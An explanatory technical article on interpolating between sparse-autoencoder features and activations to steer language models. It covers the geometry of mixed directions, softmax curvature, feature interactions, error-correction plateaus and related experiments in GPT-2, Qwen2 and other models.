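# Steering neural networks by interpolating between dictionary features, and how predictable the effects are

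## What it means to interpolate between two features

Steering controls a neural network by changing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing its input or its trained weights. In the most common form, an experimenter adds a fixed direction that represents a concept to the network's internal state, and the output moves towards that concept. In interpolation, the experimenter moves the internal state step by step from a direction for one concept towards a direction for another, and observes the output along the way. The directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state down into components from a large dictionary, most of which people can label. Many researchers have steered with a single component, but few have traced a path between two, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments. How far that evidence applies to interpolation depends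 on exactly what each experimenter mixed.

### Activations, the residual stream and the dictionary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running activation at each position, called the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this description, in which each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back to it. An experimenter can therefore add a vector at any layer, and every later layer will receive it as part of its input.

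The individual numbers in the residual stream mean little when read one at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, worked from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they fit in more directions than they have dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes an activation value for every feature i in the dictionary:

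f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i and b_i are learned weights, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, which leaves most features switched off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum plus a learned constant:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i

The vector d_i is the feature's decoder direction, and it is the vector that people normally use to steer. Training adjusts all these weights to keep the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

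L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)·‖d_i‖

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction loss. The sum is the sparsity loss, which penalizes every active feature so that the autoencoder learns to use few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The penalty includes the length ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the activation values and lengthening the directions to match.

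Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated over ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A path made of dictionary features cannot reach the remaining variance, which may be up to 35%. Newer autoencoders enforce sparsity in other ways. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K largest activation values, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every value below a learned threshold (*LangFIR*, 2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an open collection of autoencoders for seven Qwen models, uses Top-K with K at 50 or 100.

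A person or another language model labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label describes strong activations best. One feature in Sonnet responds almost only to the Golden Gate Bridge at its highest values, but at lower values it also responds to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a weak activation indicates low confidence, that it marks a related idea, or that the autoencoder separates features imperfectly. Whichever is right, the labels are least reliable in the middle of an interpolation path at natural strengths.

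### Steering with one feature

*Qwen-Scope* writes the basic step as

h' = h + αd

where h is the activation, d the decoder direction and α the steering coefficient. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The model carries on from h' as if it had computed that vector itself. In one demonstration, the Qwen Team activated a feature for classical Chinese while a model continued a story in modern Chinese, and the continuation shifted into a classical literary style.

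The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues used a variant of the basic step called clamping, which holds the feature's activation at a chosen value c whatever the input. This amounts to adding (c − f_i(x))·d_i. With c at ten times the feature's maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours as a public demonstration. It advised users who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic produced these replies without retraining the model or hiding instructions in the prompt. However, ten times the maximum is far outside the range the model produces without steering. At the midpoint of an interpolation path of the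 same strength, the feature would still be at five times its maximum, which is also far outside that range.

### Five operations under one name

Researchers use "interpolation" for at least five operations. In the table, t runs from 0 to 1, A and B are the two concepts or inputs, and s is the steering coefficient.

| What the experimenter mixes | Activation at step t | Dictionary features? |
|---|---|---|
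| Two decoder directions | h + s[(1−t)d_A + t·d_B] | Yes |
| The activation values of two features | h − t·a·d_A + t·b·d_B | Yes |
| The whole sparse codes of two inputs | decoded from (1−t)f(x_A) + t·f(x_B) | Yes, all the active ones |
| Two real activations | (1−t)h_A + t·h_B | No |
| Points along a curved path | γ(t), with γ(0) = h_A and γ(1) = h_B | Usually not |

In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) applied the formula for mixing two directions to a 14-billion-parameter language model, using averaged activations instead of decoder directions. To get a vector for Steven Spielberg, they averaged the model's activations over 100 excerpts from his films and subtracted the average over 100 neutral passages. They made a vector for Martin Scorsese the same way, scaled both to length 1 and mixed them in five steps.

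Their algebra brings out a catch that applies just as much to dictionary features. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity ρ (1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles), then

‖(1−t)d_A + t·d_B‖² = 1 − 2t(1−t)(1−ρ)

A mixture of two unit-length directions is shortest at the midpoint, where its length is √((1+ρ)/2) and ρ is the cosine similarity between the directions. Sahoo and Shenk measured ρ at about 0.29, which gives a midpoint length of 0.80. For directions at right angles, the length is 0.71, almost a third shorter than either direction alone. Unless the experimenter rescales the mixture, it therefore steers the network less strongly at the midpoint, and a weak effect there may be due to the shorter length rather than the two concepts.

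Trading activation values starts from an input on which feature A is already active, at value a, and reduces A to zero while raising B from zero to b. If a and b both equal s, the activation changes by s(d_B − d_A), just as it does when mixing directions. However, trading values starts from an activation that the model produced unaided, whereas mixing directions first pushes h along d_A, perhaps well past any natural value.

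With an SAE, mixing whole sparse codes adds very little to interpolating between the activations themselves. The decoder is a weighted sum plus a constant, so a half-and-half mixture of two codes decodes to exactly the half-and-half mixture of their reconstructions, which differs from the same mixture of the original activations only by reconstruction error. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) instead mixed the codes of two images and decoded the mixture with a stack of non-linear layers, so the result could be far from a mixture of the two pictures. Good image morphs from mixed codes are therefore not evidence that mixing SAE codes will do anything similar.

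Mixing real activations doesn't require a dictionary. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) did it during training, blending the hidden states of two examples, along with their labels, to improve a classifier. Curved paths usually don't require a dictionary either. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) bent its paths to stay near activations that a model had produced for a range of characters. These experiments show how a network responds as its internal state changes, but the results apply only partly to dictionary features. Two real activations can differ in hundreds of features, while a path between two decoder directions is designed to change only two.

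### Telling a blend from a jump

Four questions about such a path need separate answers: whether the output differs from a straight blend, whether the intermediate outputs are coherent, whether they differ from or improve on the outputs from blending the inputs, and whether anyone could have predicted them.

For the straight blend, let m(t) be any measurement of the output at step t, such as the probability of a certain next token. A straight blend would give

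m(t) = (1−t)·m(0) + t·m(1)

and any other curve is non-linear. A good deal hangs on the choice of m. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum, on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model's answer changed from 2 to 3. There is no reply halfway between those two, so a gradual change could show up only in the probabilities behind them. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, a style classifier gave the text a probability of nearly 1.0 of being Spielberg's for every mixture up to t = 0.5. The figure was still 0.97 at t = 0.75 and fell to 0.49 at pure Scorsese. That is plainly no straight line. Sahoo and Shenk interpret it as one direction dominating the other, but since even pure Scorsese steering reached only an even split, the classifier may partly have picked up the model's default style.

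Interpolation can easily have non-linear effects without producing an intermediate idea. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for brain science in Sonnet. Along a path from the first to the second, the model might write about the bridge until t = 0.5 and about neurons after that. Or it might move gradually from the bridge to its cables, then to cables that carry signals, then to nerves. The sudden jump is further from a straight blend, but only the gradual change contains an intermediate idea. Gibberish in the middle of the path would also be non-linear.

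Coherence therefore needs its own measure. Each output should be fluent and of a kind the model produces unsteered, and the series should change gradually. Berthelot and colleagues scored realism and smoothness separately on small images of a single line, where a correct interpolation rotates the line from one angle to the other. An autoencoder they trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) tended to repeat the first image and then jump to the last. It scored 0.74 on smoothness, where 0 is perfect, while an adversarial autoencoder scored 0.14. The dropout autoencoder was slightly better on realism, at 2.85 thousandths against 3.26, so measuring realism alone would have missed its abrupt jump.

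An output can also resemble an even blend and still be incoherent. In an illustrative example, Xu and colleagues steered a model along a straight line between averaged activations for a conflict-averse pediatrician and a combative trial lawyer. At the midpoint, the model responded to a colleague's public criticism by saying it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism", which reflects both characters but isn't how any one person would talk.

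Automatic scores can be misleading. Sahoo and Shenk found that, under their strongest steering, text from mixtures at t = 0.25 and 0.5 had a perplexity of about 8 to 9, compared with roughly 20 and 28 for the pure directions. Perplexity is lower when the unsteered model assigns a text higher probability, so the mixtures looked more fluent. But average sentence length rose sharply in the same region, which Sahoo and Shenk describe as syntactic degeneration.

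### The input-space baseline, and what replaces it in text

Interpolating inside a network is useful only if it produces something that blending the inputs would not. Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, while *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) reported that mixing at deeper layers gave visibly more plausible pictures. Text has no comparable baseline, because tokens are discrete. No token lies halfway between "apples" and "bananas", and shuffling the words of two sentences together produces a jumble.

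One substitute is to mix token embeddings, which have midpoints because they are vectors. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) put a mixture of "apples" and "bananas" into prompts for several open models. When the question was whether the mixture was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no as the mixture moved from apples to bananas. When the question was about its most common colour, Llama 3 and a few of the other models answered "green" partway along, although the endpoints gave red and yellow. Marro and colleagues interpret this as knowledge of a fruit between the two. Another possible explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green, so green may be a shared second choice that wins once neither red nor yellow has full support. Under either explanation, this baseline already departs from a straight blend, so an unexpected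 midpoint between two dictionary features isn't evidence in favour of using features if mixed embeddings produce it too.

Mixed embeddings are an imperfect stand-in for pixels. They sit at the bottom of the residual stream, so comparing them with mixed features means comparing two depths of one network. They also require tokens that pair up position by position, which two whole passages seldom do. A prompt that names both concepts avoids the pairing problem. For example, an instruction to write about the Golden Gate Bridge and neuroscience together shows how the unsteered model combines them, usually in fluent text. But wording such as "mostly about the bridge" gives only coarse control over the proportions. To improve on such prompts, steering would have to offer finer gradations or produce intermediate ideas that the prompts fail to bring out.

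### What counts as a forecast

A prediction has to be made before the run and be specific enough to turn out wrong. "The text will move from A to B" is barely specific enough. It is harder to predict where the output will switch from A to B, what the midpoint will be about and whether it will stay fluent, and some of these may be more predictable than others. The length formula needs only the angle between the two vectors, so Sahoo and Shenk could have predicted that their mixtures would steer less strongly and damage fluency less. Consistent with this, perplexity was lower at t = 0.25 and t = 0.5. But the formula predicts the same improvement at t = 0.75 as at t = 0.25, and they do not list t = 0.75 among the settings that held up.

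The prediction for moral tone did worse. At a steering coefficient of 1, the average score was lowest at t = 0.25, at about −0.38, and close to 0 at pure Scorsese. The natural guess was a steady fall from +1 (Spielberg's optimism) to −1 (Scorsese's darkness). Even pure Spielberg steering gave scores spread between roughly −1.0 and 0.25, so the dip itself is uncertain, but the guess clearly failed. Sahoo and Shenk attribute the result to interference between the two styles, an explanation they reached after seeing it. Marro and colleagues go further and call the meanings of mixed embeddings non-predictable, arguing that such vectors hardly ever occurred in training. That is a reason to expect prediction to be difficult, but measuring how difficult requires people or programs to record their guesses before seeing the results.

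## Theory: what a straight path should do to the output

Predicting the output along an interpolation path requires an assumption about how activations represent concepts. The usual starting assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents concepts as directions in its activations. Definite predictions about the activation at each step of the path follow from this hypothesis. The output also depends on how later layers process that activation, and there are several competing accounts of how they do so.

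### The linear representation hypothesis

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah reduced the linear representation hypothesis to two claims. The first, composition as addition, is that a network represents several concepts together by adding their directions. The second, intensity as scaling, is that the length of each direction in the sum represents how strongly the concept is present, or perhaps how confident the model is that it is present. For example, a text that probably, but not certainly, refers to Monday tends to produce a smaller Monday component. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes both claims and presents trained steering vectors that violate them, but the claims remain a clear statement of what a straight path should do.

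Suppose the vector added at step t is a mix of two decoder directions, s(1−t)d_A + s·t·d_B. The first claim implies that both concepts are present at every step between the ends. The second implies that A's strength is proportional to 1−t and B's to t. Halfway between the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, both subjects are then present at half strength, and neither claim implies a third idea between them. If a third idea appears in the output, later layers must have produced it by combining the two.

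In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) give a text sample that fits this prediction. They steered the language model Gemma-2-9B towards a combination of a poverty direction and a female direction, each made by averaging activation differences between paired prompts. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", the model described a homeless woman with no money.

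Concepts that belong to one family, such as the days of the week, may behave differently. Olah cares more about the two claims than about whether each concept has its own single direction, and allows for features that span several dimensions. Each point of such a feature defines a ray from zero. Moving along the ray changes the intensity, and moving at an angle to it changes the meaning, so midnight on Tuesday might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday but have only 22% of the full length, so the activation would represent a sensible intermediate idea very faintly.

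A midpoint can also be ambiguous. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. There, the point halfway between a red circle and a blue square is the same as the point halfway between a red square and a blue circle, because both contain half of each colour and half of each shape. Smith worries that a large enough dictionary would learn a separate feature for every combination, and that the labels would hide the ambiguity.

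Smith also distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith considers the weak form well supported but called the strong form much more speculative, and in a later review of the essay wished that its title had said "is wrong". Interpolation requires only the weak form, provided that both endpoints are features the network represents as directions, and a readable label isn't enough to establish that they are.

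Even for well-behaved features, adding a concept to an activation is easier than recovering it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the network embeds features as directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear readout can recover them. Steering depends on linear representation, but predicting the output usually requires linear accessibility too, because later layers have to recover the strengths of A and B. Suppose a later layer reads B by projecting the added vector onto d_B, and the two unit-length directions have cosine similarity ρ. The reading is s[(1−t)ρ + t], so at the A end it is sρ instead of zero. With s = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the layer reads B at strength 1 when no B has been added. This unwanted reading, called interference, changes the starting value, but the reading still varies linearly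 with t.

### Why the dictionary itself adds no bend

The halfway mixture of two sparse codes decodes to the halfway point between their reconstructions, and the same holds at every other step. Let z_A and z_B be the two codes, meaning the full lists of activation values, and let D be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. The reconstruction of the first input is b_dec + Dz_A. Decoding a mixture gives

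b_dec + D[(1−t)z_A + t·z_B] = (1−t)(b_dec + Dz_A) + t(b_dec + Dz_B)

because (1−t)b_dec + t·b_dec is just b_dec. Any bend in the output therefore arises in the layers after the decoder.

The one exception is when experimenters run the mixed activation back through the encoder to see which features are active in it, because the encoder isn't linear. Suppose feature A's value before the ReLU falls from 4 to −4 along the path, while B's rises from −4 to 4. At the midpoint both values are zero, so the encoder outputs zero for both features, although the mixed code contained each at strength 2.

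The opposite error, a new feature that appears only in the middle, is impossible with a ReLU encoder at the layer where the mixing takes place. A feature's value before the ReLU changes linearly along the path, so if it is negative at both ends, it is negative throughout. The same argument applies to a JumpReLU encoder, with learned thresholds in place of zero. It fails for a Top-K encoder, which keeps only the K largest values. Suppose K is 1 and three features have values 5, 0 and 4 at one end and 0, 5 and 4 at the other. The encoder drops the third feature at both ends but keeps it at the midpoint, where the values are 2.5, 2.5 and 4. With a Top-K dictionary such as *Qwen-Scope*, a new feature at the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that the network has combined two concepts.

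### Straight logits, curved probabilities

In its last step, a language model turns a score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. The softmax function does this by taking the exponential of every logit and dividing by the total. With only two possible answers, the probability of B depends on ℓ, the logit of B minus the logit of A:

P(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ))

Suppose that everything before the softmax is linear and ℓ runs steadily from −4 to +4.

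| t | Logit difference | Probability of B | Straight blend of the end probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 1 | +4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

About four-fifths of the change in probability happens in the middle half of the path. If the logit difference ran from −8 to +8, the middle half would contain nearly all of it. A model that is more confident at the ends will therefore seem to switch more abruptly, even if its layers process the mixture in the same way. The switch can also happen away from the centre. A difference that runs from −2 to +6 crosses zero at t = 0.25, which an experimenter could predict from the two ends alone.

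Sahoo and Shenk's results for Spielberg and Scorsese may be partly of this kind. Their classifier gave probabilities of 0.97 at t = 0.75 and 0.49 at t = 1. Converting these to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), undoes the softmax curve and gives about 3.5 and 0. A straight line through those two points reaches 7 at t = 0.5, a probability of 0.999, and keeps rising towards pure Spielberg. The conversion is rough if the figures are averages over many texts. But a straight line in log-odds would produce the long stretch at nearly 1.0, so that stretch doesn't by itself show that one style dominated the other.

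With three or more possible answers, logits that change linearly can produce a new answer in the middle of the path. Suppose the logit for "red" falls from 4 to 0, the logit for "yellow" rises from 0 to 4, and the logit for "green" stays at 3. The probability of "green" is 0.27 at each end and 0.58 at the midpoint, where it is the most likely answer. This shared-second-choice explanation for the green mixture of apples and bananas that Marro and colleagues observed requires no knowledge of a fruit in between.

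In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied steering with one averaged-activation vector in a simplified transformer, where the logits are exactly linear in the steering coefficient. They proved that most tokens' probabilities nevertheless rise to a single peak and then fall, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it. This happens because a token's log-probability changes at a rate equal to the slope of its own logit minus the average slope of all tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. Stronger steering moves probability towards the tokens with the largest slopes, which raises the average, and each token's probability starts to fall once the average exceeds its own slope.

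Their model unrealistically assumes that every concept is a separate set of tokens. However, the argument about slopes needs only linear logits, so it applies to any straight path, including one between two dictionary features. If the logits are linear, the probability of a single token can rise and then fall along the path, but it can't fall and then rise, so a dip proves that something before the softmax is non-linear.

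### Weaker steering in the middle

Between unit-length directions at right angles, a straight mixture shrinks to 0.71 at the midpoint. Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, follows the arc between the directions instead of cutting across it. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), which applies slerp inside a language model that fills in masked text, gives a formula that in the present notation is

slerp(t) = [sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω]·d_A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·d_B, with Ω = arccos ρ

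For directions at right angles, the slerp midpoint is 0.71d_A + 0.71d_B, where the straight mixture has 0.5 of each. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that every point on this path has length 1 and that the angle from d_A grows in proportion to t. Rescaling a straight mixture to length 1 does not make the angle grow in proportion to t. Between two directions at right angles, the rescaled mixture turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, which could look like a jump in the output. Slerp fails only when the directions are exactly opposite, because there is then no single shortest arc.

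In a perfectly linear network, the midpoint of a straight path gives exactly the average of the two end effects. Slerp between orthogonal directions gives 1.41 times that average at its midpoint, so it would add a curve where the network has none. Slerp is therefore not inherently more correct than a straight path. The vector's loss of length along the straight path matters when the output depends on passing some threshold of strength, and running both paths is a way to test for this.

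Slerp between decoder directions also fixes only the length of the added vector. The length of the steered activation still depends on how h overlaps with each direction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) restores the activation's original length after steering, on the grounds that lengths at a given layer vary little between inputs. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured lengths in seven models and found that they vary less between inputs in Llama and Qwen models than in Gemma. Linear classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment about as well from an activation's direction as from the whole vector, but performed near chance when given only its length.

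Length still affected fluency. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards one averaged-activation direction, they got lower perplexity by letting the length grow modestly than by holding it fixed. The reduction was by a factor of up to 1.8, and the concept's effect changed little. Matching lengths makes two paths comparable, but it may not give the most fluent text.

### When two features interact

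Later layers can also bend the path themselves. To see how, let m be a smooth measurement of the output, such as a logit difference. Let g be its gradient at h (its slope in each direction) and H its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change). Expanding to second order,

m(h + αd_A + βd_B) ≈ m(h) + α g·d_A + β g·d_B + ½α² d_AᵀHd_A + ½β² d_BᵀHd_B + αβ d_AᵀHd_B

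The terms in α² and β² describe how each feature's own effect curves as the feature gets stronger. The αβ term is the interaction, which measures how much one feature changes the effect of the other. On a path of constant total strength, α = s(1−t) and β = st, so αβ = s²t(1−t). The interaction is zero at both ends and, if the curvature stays roughly constant, largest at the midpoint, where αβ = s²/4.

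Multiplication inside the network is one source of interactions. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that squares a number by multiplying two copies of it. If both copies equal 3, adding 1 to the first raises the result from 9 to 12, and adding 2 to the second instead raises it to 15. Adding these separate effects, 3 and 6, to the original 9 gives 18, but making both changes together gives 4 × 5 = 20. Attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, also multiplies activations together and so produces the same type of interaction.

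A bend in the path is not yet proof of an interaction. Subtracting the straight blend of the two ends from the expansion leaves

−½s²t(1−t)·(d_B − d_A)ᵀH(d_B − d_A)

which combines the interaction with the curvature of each feature on its own. To isolate the interaction at a given step, an experimenter needs four runs, one unsteered, one with αd_A, one with βd_B and one with both:

I = m(both) − m(A alone) − m(B alone) + m(unsteered)

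*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of this for activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces one component's activation with its value on another input. The interaction between two changes δ₁ and δ₂ equals δ₁ᵀH̄δ₂, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram that the changes span. The size of the interaction can't exceed the product of the two step lengths and the greatest curvature in that region, and the interaction is zero if the later layers are affine (a linear map plus a constant). The algebra is the same when the two changes are αd_A and βd_B.

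Vaidvanathan and colleagues also looked for interactions in 129 transformers compiled from short programs, and found essentially none in 99 of them. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs, but trained models are not guaranteed to be organized this way.

Two features can interact in probability even when their effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose that A and B each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. Either feature alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, but both together raise it to 0.50, an interaction of 0.28 beyond the sum of their separate effects.

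Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, prove a matching result for the curvature of a token's log-probability. The curvature has two parts, one from the softmax combined with the slopes of the later layers, and one from the bending of those layers. They expect the softmax part to dominate in most cases. If that is right, measuring logits instead of log-probabilities would remove most of the curvature. They also estimated the curvature in 36 combinations of model, task and layer, and the largest value in each was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The log-probability could therefore curve by very different amounts along two straight paths of equal length, depending on how closely d_B − d_A lines up with a few sensitive directions.

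When the second-order terms are small, the forecast is simple. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all the logits at h. The predicted change at step t is

s[(1−t)·Jd_A + t·Jd_B]

so one calculation for each feature forecasts the whole path. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the same approximation to explain why steering one dictionary feature should disturb others, but offers it only as motivation for a set of statistical predictors.

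Doubling s doubles the first-order effect and quadruples the second-order terms. The forecast should be most accurate near natural activation values, and there is little reason to trust it at ten times a feature's maximum. The slopes also depend on h, so a forecast made for one prompt may fail on another. Recalculating the slopes partway along the path should help. In the squaring example, applying one change and then approximating again recovers the missing interaction.

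### Error correction: flat stretches and sudden changes

A slope measured at one point can't reveal a threshold further along the path. Research on superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect thresholds. Superposition is the storage of more features than an activation has dimensions, and the resulting interference could build up from layer to layer.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed networks that compute with features stored this way in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), for example by checking, for every pair of features, whether both are present. Stacking such layers directly could make the errors grow exponentially, so they inserted error-correction layers, which reduce small amounts of interference between features. They proved that such layers can exist for on-or-off features, as long as few are active at once and the number of features is at most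 roughly the network's width to the power of 1.5. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) similarly uses a ReLU to remove noise that is small enough.

A made-up filter shows what this would do to a path:

q(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

Suppose a layer returns 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75, and rises linearly in between. If the strength of B rises steadily from 0 to 1, one such layer confines the whole change to the middle half of the path, a second to the middle quarter, and a third to the middle eighth. The output is therefore flat near each end of the path and changes rapidly in the middle, and this change gets sharper as more layers separate the steering from the measurement.

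If later layers register a feature only above a threshold strength θ, which concepts register at the midpoint could also depend on the steering coefficient s and the shape of the path. A straight path gives each feature a strength of 0.5s at the midpoint, so later layers register both A and B there if s is more than 2θ, and neither if s is between θ and 2θ. Slerp between directions at right angles keeps each feature at 0.71s at the midpoint, so both register once s exceeds 1.41θ.

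*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) also predicts that a random push spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below its threshold, while a push of the same size along a single feature should cross the threshold early. By the same reasoning, a push along an even mixture of two features should have to go further to cross a threshold than a push along either feature alone.

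Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on pairs of directions, including the decoder directions of 33 frequently active dictionary features in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations towards mixtures of each pair, keeping the activations' length constant, and recorded how far they had to rotate them before a late layer changed by a set amount. They summarized the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if only the overall size of the push matters and infinite if each feature has an independent threshold. The mean p was 2.28 for dictionary features and 2.42 for averaged-activation directions, compared with 2.03 for random directions.

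The difference is consistent but small in practice. By their formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone, measured by the sine of the angle. This factor is 1.04 for dictionary features and would be 1.41 with independent thresholds. The true exponent p may be higher, because imperfect directions lower the measured value. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. Even if p were 3.4, the mixture would have to go only 1.15 times as far.

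Several groups have measured plateaus around the activations of language models, but error correction is only one possible cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a network might pull any stray activation back towards the region where its own activations normally lie, regardless of which features are involved. It is also unsettled how much trained networks compute in superposition at all. Bhagat and colleagues argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) that a toy network which seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons was exploiting noise in its training targets. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a different training loss did lead a network to compute in superposition on this task. In any case, the theory predicts plateaus around natural activations, and a path between two strongly amplified decoder directions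 may begin and end well outside those plateaus.

### Measurements that separate the accounts

More than one of these mechanisms can act on the same path. An experimenter can separate them by recording logits as well as probabilities, matching lengths, and varying the steering coefficient and the layer.

| Account | What it predicts on a straight path | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
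| Linear layers, then softmax | Straight logits; each token's probability rises, falls or has a single peak | The curve disappears in logits or log-odds |
| Weaker steering mid-path | Both concepts fade around the midpoint if the output depends on total strength | The fading disappears with slerp or a rescaled mixture |
| Smooth interaction | Logits bend in proportion to t(1−t) | The four-run difference I is non-zero in logits, and quadruples when s doubles |
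| Error correction | Logits stay flat near natural activations, then change quickly | The change sharpens when steering moves to an earlier layer, and mixtures need a longer push than single features at matched length |

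## Experiments that move between two activations in language models

The error-correction account predicts that as a language model's activation moves away from a natural one, the output will barely change at first and then change quickly. To test this, experimenters move an activation from its value on one prompt towards its value on another. Most endpoints are real activations, but a few experiments use dictionary features.

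The experimenter runs the model on prompts A and B and records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token. Call these activations h_A and h_B. The experimenter then runs prompt A again, replaces that one activation with (1−t)h_A + t·h_B, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. Repeating this for many values of t gives a series of outputs y(t), which may be logits or the activations after the last layer. A common measure is the relative distance

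r(t) = ‖y(t) − y(0)‖ / ‖y(1) − y(0)‖

If the remaining layers were linear, r(t) would equal t. With a plateau at each end, r(t) stays near 0, jumps, and then stays near 1.

Distance from A's output can be misleading on its own, because the output may move away from A's without getting closer to B's. An alternative measure is the distance from y(0) divided by the sum of the distances from y(0) and y(1), which also equals t in a linear network. Only one activation changes, so even at t = 1 later layers still use context from the rest of prompt A. If the prompts differ only in their last token, the run at t = 1 reproduces the model's ordinary output for B. If they are unrelated, the run combines B's last activation with A's context, which never happens in an ordinary run.

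### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel ran an early experiment in July 2024 on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They used 10-token passages of web text and changed the last token's activation after the first layer. In one test, they turned the activation in random directions while keeping its length constant. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The divergence barely rose until they had turned a real activation by about 40 degrees, but it rose at once when they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

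Part of that flatness comes from using KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change and so starts out flat even where the logits change steadily. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-like KL curve even when they changed the activation just before the model converts it to logits, where no later layers could correct the change. They therefore preferred to measure the distance between final-layer activations, which rises gently along the early part of the path instead of staying flat. The difference between real and random starting points is more robust, since Heimersheim and Mendel used the same measure for both.

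Their second result is less certain. The output seemed to change sooner when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than when they pushed it in a random direction. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because newer baseline tests might explain much of the difference. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same ordering, but they used the same kind of random baseline, so their result doesn't remove this doubt.

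### Stable regions, and whether they follow meaning

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between two real activations. They tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured the activation after the last layer at 50 values of t.

The first experiments used six hand-picked pairs of prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, each pair differing only in the last token. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output hardly changed near either end of the path and jumped in between. For the pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", r(t) was close to a straight line. In the pairs that jumped, the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions also jumped, which rules out the softmax curve as the cause.

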